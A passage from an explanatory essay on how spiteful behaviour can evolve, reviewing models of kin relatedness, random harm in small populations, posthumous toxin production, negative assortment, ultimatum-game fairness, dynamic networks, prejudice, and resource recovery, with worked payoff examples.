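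Bursting also helps the cell's relatives, and *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* notes that toxin production is cooperative towards genetically identical cells. As with "altruistic punishment", the same act can be altruistic towards one group and spiteful towards another.

### Harming anyone at random

All these examples need some way of directing harm at less related individuals. Hamilton and several later biologists thought that spite could also evolve without this if the population was small enough. They measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor, so that the average is zero. Since the actor is perfectly related to itself, its average relatedness to the others in a population of N must be −1/(N − 1). Random harm therefore spreads if the actor loses less than 1/(N − 1) units of fitness for each unit the victim loses, as in Schaffer's test for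 stability in a small population.

Patel and colleagues agree that harm spreads under this condition but deny that it is spite. Suppose that harm leaves the actor with 1 fewer surviving offspring and the victim with 10 fewer, before other young fill the freed places. If the population stays at size N, 11 places become available. If everyone's offspring have an equal chance of filling them, the actor's offspring fill an average of 11/N places.

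| Population | Places the actor's offspring gain | Actor's overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.83 | +0.83 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.52 | −0.48 |

Harming random victims spreads only when it leaves the actor with more surviving offspring, so it is selfish. In a population of N, the actor's relatedness to a random victim is −1/(N − 1). This term represents the actor's own share of the reduced competition, though it looks like a benefit to relatives. When the actor is excluded from the comparison group, random victims are as related to the actor as everyone else is, so their relatedness is zero and spite against them cannot evolve.

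The calculation for animals with oversized territories gives the same result. In the model that Patel and colleagues reanalyse, the stable territory size is 1/(aN), where a is the reproduction an animal loses for each extra unit of territory and N is the population size, so doubling the population halves the stable size. This holds for both ways of measuring relatedness, however many offspring leave home. If few leave, an animal's neighbours are more likely to be relatives, but its own offspring also compete more with them, and the two effects cancel out.

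Male fig wasps also fit this explanation. They fight over females inside a fig, and fight much more when there are fewer males. Killing one of three rivals gives a male a larger share of the benefit than killing one of thirty, even if he attacks at random.

Daniel Krupp has proposed classifying harm by its immediate effects instead. On that view, an animal that loses offspring by defending extra land is spiteful even if its surviving offspring later benefit. Patel and colleagues object that this groups together two kinds of harm that evolve for different reasons. Their definition seems more useful for explaining evolution, but Krupp's may be easier to apply to animals that researchers can watch only briefly.

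### Harm after death

*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (Mullon, Peña and Lehmann, 2024) describes a case in which the actor cannot benefit because it is already dead. In the model, individuals live in separate patches and can give up some of their own fitness to make a lasting product, such as a useful resource or a toxin. This product spreads between patches, gradually breaks down, and affects only later generations.

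Whether selection favours making a toxin depends on whether the toxin ends up where the actor's descendants are. If a patch is less likely than average to contain them, poisoning it reduces competition for descendants living elsewhere. Selection can then favour making the toxin even though no individual recognises relatives or chooses victims. If the substances an actor releases stay near its descendants, selection favours making a useful resource instead.

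One set of simulations used a grid of 169 patches, each with 50 individuals. Thirty per cent of the young moved to a new patch, usually close by, while the toxin travelled about eight patches on average. Toxin production evolved, as the equations predicted. In general, spite was more likely when individuals and toxins moved often, when the toxin broke down quickly, and when either individuals or toxins travelled much farther than the other.

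However, the effect is very weak. With 8,450 individuals, the formula that Mullon and colleagues use gives a relatedness no lower than −1/8,449. An act that lowered the actor's fitness by 1 would therefore have to lower the fitness of later generations by more than 8,449 in total. Spite can still evolve in the simulations because making a small amount of toxin barely lowers the producer's fitness. The loss rises with the fourth power of the amount, so making a tenth as much toxin causes only a ten-thousandth of the loss. The model shows that this kind of spite is possible, but it would probably be rare if making even a little toxin caused a large loss of fitness.

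This refutes the claim that spite requires discrimination between relatives and non-relatives if discrimination means recognising relatives or choosing whom to harm. But the harm still has to fall on individuals who are less related to the producer than average. If the toxin spread evenly over every patch, average relatedness to its victims would be zero, and selection would not favour producing it. The condition that Patel and colleagues derived therefore still holds, but their conclusion that spite "requires kin discrimination" is too strong if it means that animals must recognise their relatives.

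The rest of the disagreement is partly about definitions. Patel's team and the biologists they criticise expect the same behaviour in small populations but disagree about whether to call it spite. The new result is that the movement of animals and toxins can direct harm at less related individuals. The territory model could not have shown this, because in that model harm always falls on neighbours, who are at least as closely related to the actor as anyone else.

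The toxin is also costly to the actor under Patel's own definition, which counts only offspring that survive to adulthood. It affects the next generation only once they are adults, so any reduction in competition helps the actor's grandchildren and later descendants but not the actor itself.

### When opposites meet

The same reasoning applies to behaviour that people copy from each other, but the outcome then depends on how often people who behave in one way meet people who behave in another, rather than on genetic relatedness. Negative assortment means that people meet those who behave differently from them more often than they would by chance.

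Suppose everyone has the strangers' choice of paying 1 to destroy 5. Spiteful players always pay, and social players never do. Each player meets someone of the other type with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. Spiteful players lose 1 by paying, but their chance of meeting a spiteful partner is r lower than a social player's, so on average they lose 5r less to others. They do better than social players if 5r is above 1, which means r is above 0.2.

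In general, r must be greater than the actor's loss divided by the loss inflicted. This is Hamilton's condition with r in place of −R. If the actor loses 1 and the victim loses 10, r must be above 0.1. The condition holds whether behaviour spreads through genes or imitation.

### Fair offers from spiteful responders

In 2014 Patrick Forber and Rory Smead used negative assortment to explain fair offers in the ultimatum game. They found that negative assortment allows spiteful strategies to emerge and that fairness then evolves because of those strategies, according to *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025).

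In a simple version of the game, two players divide 10 twice, each proposing once and responding once. The proposer can offer either 1 or 5. Unfair players offer 1 and accept any offer. Spiteful players offer 1 but reject anything below 5. Fair players offer 5 and reject anything below 5. The table shows what the player in each row earns in total.

| | Meets an unfair player | Meets a spiteful player | Meets a fair player |
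|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfair player** | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| **Spiteful player** | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| **Fair player** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When everyone is unfair, a spiteful player who rejects a low offer gives up 1 and reduces the proposer's payoff by 9. By the rule above, spite can spread if r is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Once spiteful players are common, low offers are often rejected. A fair player then earns 5 against a spiteful one, while an unfair player earns 1, so fair offers can spread too.

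Fair offers can arise in this model without anyone caring about fairness. Proposers offer half because responders would reject a smaller offer, and spiteful responders demand half but offer only 1 when they propose. Fair offers are therefore weak evidence that people evolved to value fairness. But this explanation depends on people often meeting others unlike themselves, which is an assumption of the model.

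### Spite on changing networks

*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows how negative assortment could arise by itself. In the simulations, 50 players each choose someone to visit in every round. The visitor and the host then play a game like the strangers' choice. Players become more likely to return to hosts with whom they earned more, and they gradually forget old experiences. Occasionally, a player compares their average payoff per meeting with another player's and copies that player if the other payoff is higher.

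Social and spiteful players both learn to visit social players, who do no harm. Spiteful players therefore get few visitors and mostly meet the social players they visit. Social players can't turn visitors away, so they meet both types. As a result, spiteful players can get a higher average payoff per meeting than social players, even though spite never raises a player's own payoff in any single meeting.

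Fulker and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which a single spiteful player enters a social population. With the strangers' payoffs, the spiteful player visits one social player and gets 9. On average, that social player also meets two other social players and earns 5 + 10 + 10, or 8.33 per meeting, so it copies the spiteful player. In this version, spite spreads if the spiteful player loses less than a third as much as the social player it harms.

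The usual rule about assortment fails here. In the simpler version with 50 players, when spite first spreads, players on average still meet their own type slightly more often than they would by chance, even though the spiteful player meets only social players.

The result depends heavily on how people judge success. The social player in this example earned a total of 25, and the spiteful player earned 9. When Fulker and colleagues made players copy those with higher total payoffs, spite quickly died out. Copying based on average payoffs might make sense if people notice how well a typical encounter goes, but someone with a larger number of profitable encounters would usually end up richer. In a version based on biological reproduction, spite still spread, though less reliably.

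For spite to succeed, players must also forget old experiences quickly enough to stop visiting former friends who have become spiteful. Spite spread widely when old experiences lost 1 per cent of their weight each round, but did not become dominant when they lost only 0.1 per cent. Spite would probably also be less successful if players could refuse visitors, since social players could then avoid most of the harm.

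### Prejudice

In the model Patra and colleagues study, players meet at random and divide a sum in the ultimatum game. We again take the sum to be 10, with low offers and demands of 1 and high ones of 5. Some players are prejudiced and recognise each other. They raise low offers and reduce high demands by e when they meet another prejudiced player, and they are less generous to everyone else. Unprejudiced players treat everyone alike.

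A spiteful player normally offers 1 and demands 5, so two of them can't agree. If both are prejudiced, they offer each other 1 + e and demand 5 − e. They reach a deal if

1 + e ≥ 5 − e

so e must be at least 2. In general, the threshold is half the difference between the high and low offers.

The share of players with spiteful strategies jumps when prejudice reaches a threshold. In a population of 100 under strong selection, the share rises to about half. The jump does not occur if prejudiced players are hostile to outsiders but do not favour their own group. Prejudice helps spiteful players because it lets them refuse outsiders while still making deals with each other.

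Harm should be rare even when half the population has a spiteful strategy. Almost everyone is prejudiced by that point, so there are few outsiders left to refuse, and above the threshold, prejudiced players always accept each other's offers. Patra and colleagues warn that strong prejudice could cause a sudden outbreak of spite, but their result seems to show a sudden rise in willingness to harm outsiders more than a rise in harm itself.

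### A resource that needs time to recover

Refusing a deal can also save a shared resource. In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026), an owner repeatedly bargains with someone who can harvest a resource, such as fish from a lake. The owner offers either half or 5 per cent of the harvest. If they agree, the harvest depletes the resource; otherwise nobody harvests and it can recover.

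If the fish stock grows quickly, the lake recovers after one poor round even if people keep fishing, and fair deals are common. If it grows slowly, the lake recovers only when a deal fails. In the slow case, low offers and refusals become common when fish are scarce, and fair deals can become common when fish are plentiful. Each fair deal depletes the lake again, which restarts the cycle. Patra and colleagues compare only these two growth rates and do not give an exact rate at which one pattern replaces the other.

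Their payoffs do show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a poor harvest is worth a fraction n of a good one, and after each round there is a probability d of another. Starting from a depleted lake, the players could make fair deals every round and always get poor harvests. Or they could refuse every other deal and get good harvests in between. Refusing earns both of them more if

n < d/(1 + d)

When the game is almost certain to continue, a poor harvest must be worth less than about half a good one. If there is only an even chance of another round, a poor harvest must be worth less than a third of a good one.

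But if both players earn more by refusing, the refusal is not spite in Hamilton's sense. Each gives up one harvest for better ones later, which is mutual benefit. The model also cannot explain why farmers on poorer land in Namibia destroyed more of each other's money, because they played only once and destroying money did not help the land recover. It may be more relevant to people who can protect a fishery or pasture by failing to agree on how to use it.

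### What the models can say about motives

In these models, a "spiteful" player is anyone who follows a particular rule, such as offering little and demanding a lot. Fulker and colleagues state that their model leaves out motives and sophisticated thinking. If anger, envy and spite all lead to the same refusals, selection through payoffs cannot favour one motive over another.

Experiments can sometimes separate motives that models combine. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) examined how people who rejected low offers divided money when they could choose any split. Some shared fairly, and their rejections look like a defence of fairness. The rejections by those who did not share fairly look more like spite or competition. A model based only on the rejections would treat both groups alike.

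The models predict how common harmful behaviour becomes over time. Even if natural selection favours spite in small groups, a person who joins one will not necessarily start to enjoy hurting others.

Fulker and colleagues suggest that punishment may have begun as a way to hurt competitors and only later become a way to enforce rules. Their simulations show that costly harm can spread before there are any rules to enforce, but they do not show that this happened in human history. Since players in the model learn by copying each other, the same process could produce a local custom within a few years, without any inherited taste for harm.
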